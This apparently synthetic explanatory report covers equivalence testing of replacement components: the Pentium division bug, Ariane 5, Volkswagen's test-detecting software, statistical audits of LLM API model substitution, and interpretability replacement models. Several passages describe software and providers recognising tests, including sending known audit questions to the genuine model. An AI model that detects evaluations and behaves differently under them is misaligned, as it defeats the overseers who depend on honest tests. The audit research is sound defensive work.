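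That factor of 90 comes from different assumptions about the operating distribution. Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely, but in spreadsheets some patterns are more common than others. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so its result for 4.1 − 1.1 is very slightly below 3. In binary, that result has the long row of 1s that the fault requires. When IBM added and subtracted random amounts of money such as $29.56, ten at a time, about one result in 2,000 was a dangerous divisor. By the same definition, about one in 13 billion would be dangerous if all patterns were equally likely. IBM took one in 1,000 as the typical rate of dangerous divisors and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would cause an error with such a divisor, which gives one error in 100 million divisions.

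Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, tried other kinds of input and got higher rates still:

| Inputs | Rate of wrong divisions |
|---|---|
| Random binary patterns (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion |
| Simulated spreadsheet arithmetic (IBM) | 1 in 100 million |
| Random calculations starting from the number 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
| Small whole numbers, each reduced by a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400 |

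The last figure counts only relative errors of at least one in a million. In Pratt's random calculations, each result could become an input to later ones, so errors also spread. Twelve divisions went wrong in the first 300 million operations and led to few other errors. Soon after the thirteenth wrong division, its results were combined with results from an earlier error, and about 1,700 more wrong numbers followed before the errors died out.

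Shirriff thinks IBM's analysis was contrived to hit numbers that trigger the fault, and he mostly sides with Intel. So does Nicely, who reckons that a wrong result on a Pentium is at least a thousand times more likely to come from faulty software than from the chip. Nicely is the only person Shirriff knows of who noticed the fault in real use. This is weak evidence about how often errors occurred, because few people would spot a wrong fifth digit in a spreadsheet, but it does suggest that the errors did little harm. Intel's error rate was correct for random patterns, but Intel was wrong to present it as the experience of an average user, because it hadn't sampled the numbers such users work with.

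Even random tests could have found the fault. By the rule of three, about 27 billion random divisions give a 95% chance of at least one error, and on Pratt's figures a Pentium could do that many in under four hours. The tester would have needed a finished chip, since software that simulates a chip is far slower, and a trusted divider to check the answers. Shirriff says the error rate was in an unlucky range, too low for Intel to catch the fault before shipping but high enough for one customer to find it.

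### An old guidance unit in a new rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, everything worked normally for the first 36 seconds, then both of the rocket's inertial reference systems, which measure its position and movement, failed at almost the same time.

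The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software carried over from Ariane 4. One routine calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large to convert. The software treated this as a fatal error and shut down the unit it was running on, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a change of course that hadn't happened.

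Omitting the protection was a reasonable choice on Ariane 4. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in a conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed that these three had physical limits or a wide margin of safety. They were right for Ariane 4's trajectories, but the margin depended on the rocket and did not carry over when the unit was reused on Ariane 5.

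The routine aligned the unit before launch, and Ariane 5 did not need its result after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown.

Comparing the old unit with the new one could not have revealed the problem, because they behaved identically when given the same inputs. Only the inputs had changed, as with the program that someone edits to count from 1. Even formal equivalence checking, which compares two designs mathematically, would have passed the software.

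The board found that neither the unit's specification nor the tests of the unit itself included Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers did simulate the whole flight, but with a program that imitated the real units' outputs. That program was itself a replacement, and it matched the real unit except on Ariane 5's trajectory, where the real unit failed. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual trajectory data, and it failed just as it had in flight. Engineers could have run such a test before the launch, and it would have been more informative than any number of tests with Ariane 4 trajectories.

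The backup did not help either, because it was a copy of the same unit and had the same software fault. The designers had in mind parts that break at random, and a second copy helps with that kind of failure.

### Software that recognised the test

Regulators in the United States tested the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, with the drive wheels on rollers and the driver following a published schedule of speeds. They inferred that a car would behave on the road as it had in the test. An engineer who tests a replacement part makes the same inference from tested to untested inputs, although the regulators were not comparing one component with another.

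In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The Passat, which the engineers drove from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, stayed at or below the limit in most driving.

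The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in a notice to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015 why the company's cars met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. The cars' software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. If the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a setting under which the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount. The agency counted about 482,000 of these cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

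Volkswagen's cars were right in the test but wrong almost everywhere else, unlike the near-copy h from earlier in the report, which was wrong at only one input. If a regulator had repeated the standard test a million times without a failure, she could have correctly said with 95% confidence that fewer than three laboratory tests in a million would fail, but the cars would have polluted just as much on the road. Random tests protect against a dishonest supplier only if he can't predict them, and Volkswagen's engineers could read the test schedule in advance.

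Emissions can differ between laboratory and road without deceit, because carmakers may reduce emission controls in some conditions, for instance to protect the engine, if they tell the regulator. Volkswagen at first blamed the road results on technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found emissions still too high. Its engineers had also departed from the published test schedule in the laboratory, running one part repeatedly on the rollers, and saw emissions climb as the run went on. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesels for the next year without an explanation.

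### How often do tests miss a difference?

These cases are well known because they went badly wrong and somebody investigated. Replacements that work don't get investigated, so a list of disasters can't show what share of tested replacements fail. The list also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and hardly any of the bugs that Mathematica's makers describe became news. They had moved their program to nearly a hundred computing environments, and they report that almost every kind of processor or operating system had bugs that affected it, particularly when new.

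Counting the failures that tests miss requires knowing where all the failures are, and the simplest way to know is to create them. Bertolino, De Angelis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cross-coverage testing of functionally equivalent programs*, using 336 small Java programs from a public collection. They arranged the programs in 140 groups, each containing programs that did the same job with different code. A tool generated a common suite of random tests for each group. The researchers then removed a feature from one program at a time by deleting a branch of its first decision or part of that decision's condition.

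The common tests missed 169 of the 274 valid modified programs (62%). Bertolino and colleagues then ran these 169 on tests that another tool had generated for the other programs in the same group, to run as much of those programs' code as possible. These tests caught 124 of the 169 (73%), and the other 45 passed these tests too.

The leap-year program from earlier in the report shows why this works. The faulty version checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. A tester can run every line of it with 2023 and 2024, and both answers are right. Nothing in the code would lead her to try 1900, because the century rule is missing. If she writes tests to run every line of a correct version, she has to try a century year that is not a leap year, such as 1900, and the faulty program fails on it.

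The 73% probably overstates the benefit of borrowing tests from another program. The borrowed tests were additional tests, and Bertolino and colleagues did not check how many of the 169 programs an equal number of extra random tests would have caught. They did make that comparison for code coverage on 22 programs, where borrowed tests raised the share of statements that ran by about 21 percentage points more than random tests did. The programs were also short and had no state, and all the faults were of one artificial kind. The original collectors had judged the programs in each group equivalent because the programs passed one another's tests and looked equivalent to a human reader. This method would not reveal a feature missing from every program in a group.

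Still, the practical advice seems sound. An engineer who has the original's code should write tests that run all of it, and then run them on the replacement.

### Fitting the remedy to the failure

That advice would have done little for Intel, since the 486 has no division table and tests that covered its code would not have aimed at the Pentium's. It would have done nothing for Ariane 5, where the original and the replacement shared their code. What would have helped depends on the kind of failure:

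| Kind of failure | Example | More tests of the same kind | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare difference | Pentium | Would find it eventually | Tests near the boundaries of the table, or a machine-checked proof |
| A changed input range | Ariane 5 | Would never find it | Running the old unit on the new rocket's trajectory |
| A deliberately hidden difference | Volkswagen | Would never find it | Tests that the software could not recognise |

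A tester looking for a rare difference has to choose inputs that are more likely to reveal it. Edelman describes a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that chooses numbers near the boundaries of the division table, where mistakes are most likely. Pratt warns that people who design tests tend to leave out any part of a table that they believe no input can reach, and that random tests have a better chance of finding errors there. He also thinks that a proof checked only by hand can do harm, because engineers who trust it may not bother with one checked by computer. Intel's repair put a 2 in all the unused entries, so no division could land on a wrong 0 and engineers no longer needed to know which entries were reachable. It also shrank the circuit that held the table by about a third.

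When a component moves to a new system, its users need a record of the limits it relied on in the old one. If Ariane 5's engineers had had a note that horizontal bias must stay below 32,768, they could have checked that limit against their own trajectory. Without such a note, they would have had to run the real unit on the new inputs or work out the limit again from the code.

Testers need to be unpredictable when a supplier wants to hide something. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, but its officials declined to give details. Testers can also look for hidden differences by reading the software, but the supplier usually controls access to it.

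An engineer can often tell in advance which of these failures to worry about. A new design for an old job, like the Pentium's divider, may differ from the original on a few unusual inputs. When an old design is given a new job, the inputs deserve more attention than the component. If the supplier profits from a pass and knows exactly what the test will be, even many good results on that test are weak evidence.

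## What do matching outputs show about copies of AI models?

People usually use a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a request, over the internet. They choose a model by name and pay its price, but they see only the text that comes back. The company providing the service could save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed copy, under the same name.

Some services do seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the makers don't sell it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.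 In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. For example, the model that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini answered most like Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper model that anyone can download.

Some of the 11 may be mistakes. Two services advertised GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, but the tool matched them to the more expensive GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which a dishonest reseller would have no reason to supply. But the tool wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves to test it. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

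### Why single answers are not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different replies to the same request.

Suppose a model prompted to name a colour outputs red 60% of the time and blue 40%, while its replacement outputs red 40% of the time and blue 60%. No single answer can distinguish them. Counting disagreements hardly helps, because the original and the replacement disagree 52% of the time, while two answers from the original disagree 48% of the time. The rule of three, which turns a long series of matches into a limit on the disagreement rate, is no use here because even a perfect copy would soon produce a mismatch. For components with random outputs, total input-output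 equivalence has to mean that, for every input, each possible output has the same probability in both components.

Many providers let users turn off the random choice, so that the software always picks the most probable token. This hides some differences, because a replacement that produced "red" 51% of the time would then always produce it, just like the original. Turning off the random choice doesn't produce exact matches either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 requests to several providers of two open models and also ran the models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with the hardware. It can also vary with the other users' requests that the machine is processing at the same time, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability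 Tracking of LLM APIs*. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in rounding can decide which one is picked, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

### The two-sample test

Much of the recent work builds on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which treats the question as a standard problem in statistics. The tester collects one sample of replies from the endpoint and another from a copy of the model she trusts, such as the published version running on her own computer. She then tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

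She can't just count how often each reply occurs, because long replies almost never repeat. Llama-3, one of the models Gao and colleagues studied, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256. They instead measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off" have a similarity of 2. The tester then calculates

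(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If both samples come from the same model, replies should be about as similar between samples as within them, so the result should be close to zero. In the colour example, two replies have similarity 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. The average similarity is 0.52 within each model's replies and 0.48 between the two models' replies, so with large samples the result is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

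To see whether chance could explain a result of 0.08, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation. If she does this 1,000 times and only 10 of the splits give a result of 0.08 or more, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had compressed or otherwise altered themselves, using 25 prompts and 250 replies from each version. Its median detection rate across the alterations was 77.4%. It was much worse at noticing when a model stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. They then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies were running in the summer of 2024, all for versions of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's model, and 11 of the 31 did. (Liang co-founded one of the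 nine companies, Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this.)

The choice of prompts affected the results. Fireworks AI's endpoint for Llama-3.1 8B passed when the prompts asked it to continue Wikipedia paragraphs but failed when they asked for computer code. A programmer should therefore test an endpoint with coding prompts.

If the tester can also see the trusted copy's probabilities, she needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that puts this reply in order with about 100 from the trusted copy, based on how highly the copy ranks the tokens in each. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order.

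Passing Gao and colleagues' test is weaker evidence than failing it, partly because samples are small and partly because the test compares replies one position at a time, so it can't detect a change in which words occur together. Suppose the original answers a pair of questions with "yes yes" or "no no", equally often, and a replacement answers with "yes no" or "no yes", also equally often. Both say yes half the time in each position. Two replies match in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or from different ones. The expected difference is therefore 0 however many replies the tester collects, even though the two models never give the same reply. Other measures of similarity can in principle detect any difference, but Gao and colleagues found that these measures needed more replies to detect the differences that occur in practice.

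Zhang and colleagues found an endpoint that passed such tests but behaved very differently on other questions. On one service, the fingerprinting tool correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash, and the endpoint passed the equality test on mathematics and science questions. On questions from a medical licensing exam, it scored about 37%, compared with 84% for the official version. The other two services had nearly the same score, so perhaps all three shared a supplier or a setting. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

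### Providers who don't want to be caught

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by substituting only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that when one reply in five came from a compressed copy, the equality test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models, the test usually missed 8-bit compression even when every reply came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues got a much better result for the same kind of compression, and it isn't clear why.

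Cai and colleagues also warn that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a test. They recommend chips that can certify which model they are running. In their trial, using such a chip reduced tokens per second by less than 3% when the machine was handling many requests at once. Customers would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, and the provider would have to agree to use the chip.

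Testers without such hardware can still do better by choosing their questions well. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, even when told to choose at random, and the options they pick most often differ between models. The tester asks five questions 50 times each and compares how often each answer appears with how often it appears in 1,000 stored answers to the same question from the genuine model.

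Some questions may not distinguish two models, so Miao and colleagues combine the five results, giving the most weight to the strongest evidence. If chance would produce the difference on one question only 0.01% of the time, and the other four questions show nothing unusual (50% each), the combined figure is 0.05%. An ordinary average would be about 40%.

The test reliably detected most of the 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 current models. For the four advertised models examined most closely, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents. These results don't show that the test would catch a compressed copy of the advertised model, because every substitute was a different model. Failing the test also doesn't prove substitution, since some genuine models failed after only a minor change of settings.

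The same counts can also show whether a provider is using a cheaper model for only some requests. If the genuine model returns "red" 60% of the time, the cheaper one 20% and the provider's endpoint 50%, then the cheaper model is probably answering about a quarter of the requests. Miao and colleagues found in simulations that such estimates became more accurate with more requests. They assume that the provider mixes in the cheaper model at a constant rate, so a provider that recognised the questions could make the estimate meaningless by changing the rate for them.

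### Detecting small changes

Models sometimes change by accident. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention bugs at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The bugs went undetected for weeks in 2025 and at their worst affected 16% of requests to one model. To detect small changes cheaply, the researchers look for requests for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

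The model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how random the choice is. With only two tokens in contention, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is its lead over the second. Suppose a small change to the model reduces this lead by 0.02:

| Lead before and after the change | Probability of the first token at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.01 |
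|---|---|---|
| 1.00, then 0.98 | 73.1%, then 72.7% | 100%, then 100% |
| 0.01, then −0.01 | 50.2%, then 49.8% | 73%, then 27% |

A tester would need tens of thousands of replies to notice the changes at T = 1, but only a few dozen for the near-tie at T = 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues found near-ties easily on most of the endpoints they tried, and their method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that also used only the text of replies. Their method follows the same principle as testing the Pentium with numbers near the boundaries of its division table.

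Some providers report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, so the tester does not have to estimate them from many replies. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints that report these probabilities, and compared each day's average probabilities with the next day's. They found 37 sudden changes, 34 of them in models that their makers had released for anyone to run. No provider confirmed the details of any change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

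In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of further training, which is probably a much smaller change than most users would notice. At least one of the 37 changes looks harmless, because only the spelling of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same. A sensitive test can show that a provider has changed something, but the user still has to decide how large a difference matters for her purpose, as regulators do for generic drugs.

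### The same score with different answers

Companies compress a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, and they usually check the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The scores are often very close. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for the original Llama-3-70B and 77.8% for an 8-bit copy. A score shows only how many answers were right, not which ones, so compression could have changed more than one answer in a hundred despite the 0.4-point difference.

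Dutta and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024). An answer flips if it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which this happens. Suppose an original and its compressed copy each answer 100 questions:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 70 | 10 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 |

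The original and the copy both score 80%, but 20 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That count may understate the change, because the two models may have given different wrong answers to some of the 10 questions they both got wrong.

If the two scores are a and b, the flip rate is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. The scores for Llama-3-70B are therefore compatible with any flip rate from 0.3% to 44%. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models often had many flipped answers even when their accuracy had barely changed, and that models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation.

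Zhang and colleagues' 2026 audit compared official models with resold versions that may not be genuine, rather than with known compressed copies. The resold versions of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat gave answers consistent with the official versions' on 81% to 97% of medical and legal questions, depending on the service and the exam.

They also compared GPT-4o-mini directly with Qwen2.5-7B, the model one service seemed to use in its place. On a set of hard science questions, the two scored 44.6% and 42.9%, so a customer who checked only that benchmark might have accepted the substitute. On competition mathematics, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%, or 13 and 3 correct answers in 90 attempts each. The gap in mathematics is very probably real, but its size is uncertain with so few correct answers.

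Answers can flip even when the model hasn't been replaced. On one legal question in the audit, the official DeepSeek-Chat answered correctly on the first of three runs and incorrectly on the other two. A tester should therefore measure how often the original's answers flip between runs, then check whether switching to the replacement produces more flips than that.

Whether the extra flips matter depends on the job. A company that uses a model to estimate the share of customer emails that are complaints may not care which emails the model gets wrong, as long as the errors balance out. A clinic that has checked the original's answers to its 50 most common questions would have to check the copy's answers to all 50.

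### Replacing parts with ones people can understand

Researchers also study a model by replacing parts that are hard to interpret with simpler ones and examining those instead. This works only if what they learn about the simpler parts generally holds for the originals.

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced one kind of layer throughout a language model with parts made of "features". Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of Texas. The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

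To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make up the difference between the original and the replacement at each step. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features explain the original's behaviour, because the corrections would produce it however bad the features were. The researchers therefore altered features inside the original model and checked whether the effects were as the replacement predicted.

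*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) shows why matching outputs on familiar inputs isn't enough to establish that a copy does the same job as the original. Friedman and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal workings and compared the results with the originals. The two versions agreed closely on inputs like those used in training, but less well on unfamiliar ones, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled. In others it did better than the original, which is just as misleading for a researcher who wants to know when the original will fail.

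### Estimating rare outputs from structure

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, two models can differ in ways that no efficient black-box test will find. Even when nobody has hidden a difference, some outputs may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, hopes to estimate how often such outputs occur by analysing the model's internal structure.

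ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together on one input in 10^18. Someone who looked only at whether outputs were catastrophic would need about 10^18 samples to see this happen once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each rate separately from about a million samples, or 3 million in total, and multiply the results. (These would be rough estimates, since each condition would hold only about once in its million samples.)

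The saving depends on the conditions being independent. No practical number of samples can establish that they are, as with programs written by separate teams, so the evidence has to come from how the model works.

ARC therefore wants a method that never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits as input, which allows about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. A tester tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. The method ARC wants would estimate it as about 0.0001, because it would count the 100 known outputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest. That would be badly wrong if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that there would then be a short structural explanation, which the method could use to correct the estimate.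 Finding such explanations is the hard part, and they may be impossible to recover from a finished network, so ARC hopes to record them during training.

So far, ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. In 2025 it developed a method for simple networks with random weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes). It reported that the method was competitive with sampling in experiments, but it had not yet published the results or a full proof. It had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In a later update, one of its researchers wrote that the method for random networks now ran more efficiently than sampling, but that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. The models people use owe their abilities to such structure, so ARC has yet to show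 that its approach can replace sampling for them.

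## If two components agree on every possible input, do they have the same function?

Suppose an engineer proves, perhaps by comparing two circuit designs, that a replacement gives the same outputs as the original for every possible sequence of inputs. The two may still have different functions, because her list of inputs and outputs may leave something out, or because the function may include how the component arrives at its outputs.

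### Why no system can tell them apart

Call the original A and the replacement B. Put each into its own copy of the same larger system, and start both copies in the same state. If the two systems ever behave differently, there must be a first moment at which they do. The following argument rules out any such moment:

1. As long as nothing has differed yet, both systems have sent their components the same inputs.
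2. A and B give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, so they have replied in the same way.
3. The two systems are therefore in the same state and have received the same reply, so they do the same thing next.
4. Nothing differs at the next moment either, and so on for as long as the systems run.

This holds even if the system feeds a component's outputs back to it. Suppose a program sends 3 to a routine that doubles numbers. The program subtracts 1 from the result, sends that back to the routine, and repeats. The routine receives 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and so on, whether it calculates x + x or 2x. A small error would double each round, but none arises because the two calculations always give the same output.

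The argument requires a complete interface, meaning that the component and the rest of the system affect each other only through the listed inputs and outputs. The rest of the system therefore can't inspect the component directly. Some programs, for example, calculate a checksum of their own files when they start and exit if it has changed. Replacing a routine with different code would stop such a program even if all the new routine's outputs were correct.

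A and B must also start in matching states. Suppose a door controller locks for an hour after three wrong codes, and an engineer replaces it when someone has just entered two. The new controller starts counting from zero, so it locks after three more wrong codes instead of one, even though the two controllers are equivalent when both start from a reset. If chance plays a part, the components' outputs must have the same probabilities, and the argument then shows only that every outcome is as likely with B as with A.

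Conversely, if A and B differ on even one sequence of inputs, someone could build a system that sends that sequence and lights a lamp only if it gets A's reply. Total equivalence is therefore necessary and sufficient for a replacement to be interchangeable with the original in every possible system, but a weaker match is usually enough for one particular system.

### What the interface leaves out

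Two password checkers both answer yes to the right password and no to everything else. One compares all eight letters before it answers. The other stops at the first wrong letter, so it answers slightly sooner. An attacker who measures the second checker's delay can work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 208 guesses. Without the timing information, the attacker might need 209 billion. Someone who counted only "yes" and "no" as outputs would call the checkers equivalent.

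Heat can matter in the same way. A replacement chip may give all the right answers but use three times as much power, overheating the battery next to it.

Testing inputs and outputs reveals only some differences in wear. A long enough sequence of inputs will distinguish a relay that fails after 100,000 operations from one that lasts for 10 million, so the two are not totally equivalent. But a new set of brake pads could stop a car in the same distance as the old set every time while grinding away the discs they press against, and a tester who recorded only stopping distances would never detect the damage.

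The artificial heart shows how hard it can be to know what belongs on the list. Surgeons want the pump to move the right amount of blood at the right pressure, and a good one does. But heart muscle also releases hormones called natriuretic peptides when blood stretches it. These make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which reduces blood volume. The usual operation removes the ventricles, the heart's two main pumping chambers, and with them the main source of one of these hormones. Some patients have produced too little urine afterwards, and doctors have given them a manufactured version of the missing hormone.

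When Cummins wrote in 1975 that circulation continues after surgeons replace a heart with a pump, nobody knew about these hormones. Adolfo de Bold and colleagues reported the hormones' effect in 1981, after finding that rats injected with an extract of heart muscle excreted far more salt. An engineer in 1975 could have matched every output of the heart known to medicine and still have built a pump that was not equivalent to a heart.

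An interface needs to include only the properties of a component that the surrounding system responds to. But claiming that an interface is complete means ruling out every other influence, so by Torabi Dashti and Basin's reasoning about prohibitions, black-box tests can refute the claim but never verify it. Engineers sometimes get round this by designing the surrounding system to respond to fewer properties. In most digital chips, each part reads its neighbours' outputs only at the ticks of a shared clock, so small differences in delay have no effect as long as the outputs settle in time.

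If two components match on every listed input but the system behaves differently, either they started in different states or something nobody listed is passing between component and system. An engineer can therefore use the substitution argument to decide what to check when a replacement fails. One might still object that the argument can't be refuted, because its defender can attribute any failure to an incomplete interface. That objection is fair if the defender had claimed to know that the interface was complete.

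### The same answers by another method

Even if the interface includes every input and output, two components that match on all of them can work in different ways. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Psychologists who model the mind usually want strong equivalence. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as a child who is good at arithmetic, but it is a poor model of how the child adds.

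Psychologists can sometimes get evidence about the procedure from how long a person takes to answer. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-grade children adding two small numbers and found that the time depended mostly on the smaller number, except for doubles such as 4 + 4. This suggests that the children usually started from the larger number and counted up, so that 6 + 2 took two steps and 5 + 4 took four. A program could produce the same answers and times by recalling each answer from memory and then pausing for the right length of time, so the inference depends on assuming that children don't do this.

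The procedure can matter to an engineer too. Suppose one program calculates income tax as 20% of income, and another looks up the answer in a table with an entry for every whole number of pounds up to 100,000. Both programs give the same answer for each of those incomes. If the government raises the rate to 22%, a programmer has to change one number in the first program but nearly every entry in the second. One could count changes to the program as inputs, but people who compare programs rarely do.

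### A machine that looks everything up

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy considered a machine that looks up its response to every possible situation in a "dictionary", where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. They thought that a suitable dictionary would let the machine pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But few people would say that such a machine thinks, and Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". McDermott (2013) quotes this remark in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, a long reply to later versions of the argument.

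In the best-known version, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines that a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one of them always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

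His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. According to the view he opposes, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of typed remarks. ("Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all.)
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a team could in principle list all the sensible ones.
3. A machine that searched the list would respond sensibly to whatever a judge typed, so it would have the capacity.
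4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The second premise is true only if we read "in principle" very generously. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott allows longer remarks and gets a tree of possible conversations with more than 10^17,000 branching points, while the volume of the observable universe is only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10^−35 metres). Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right as a reply to them, but it also means that his machine is not a practical concern for anyone who buys real components. Harwood's argument from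 program length, for instance, would rule it out.

The machine Block describes would also fail the test, because he didn't include timing in its inputs and outputs. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judge would soon notice if the machine typed all its replies at a fixed speed or with random pauses, so the programmers would have to store the timing of every character along with the text.

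Another objection is that the machine works only for tests of a fixed length. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. He grants that people would probably have an unlimited capacity if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, but says that explaining this requires describing the mental mechanisms inside a person, which a definition based on behaviour was supposed to avoid. He gives a similar answer to Daniel Dennett's suggestion that an intelligent system must also avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. That suggestion excludes the lookup machine, but only by adding a condition on what happens inside the system.

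Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of this method would stop thinking him a genius, although his moves were just as good as before. Block adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident, because it would still do almost nothing with the judge's words.

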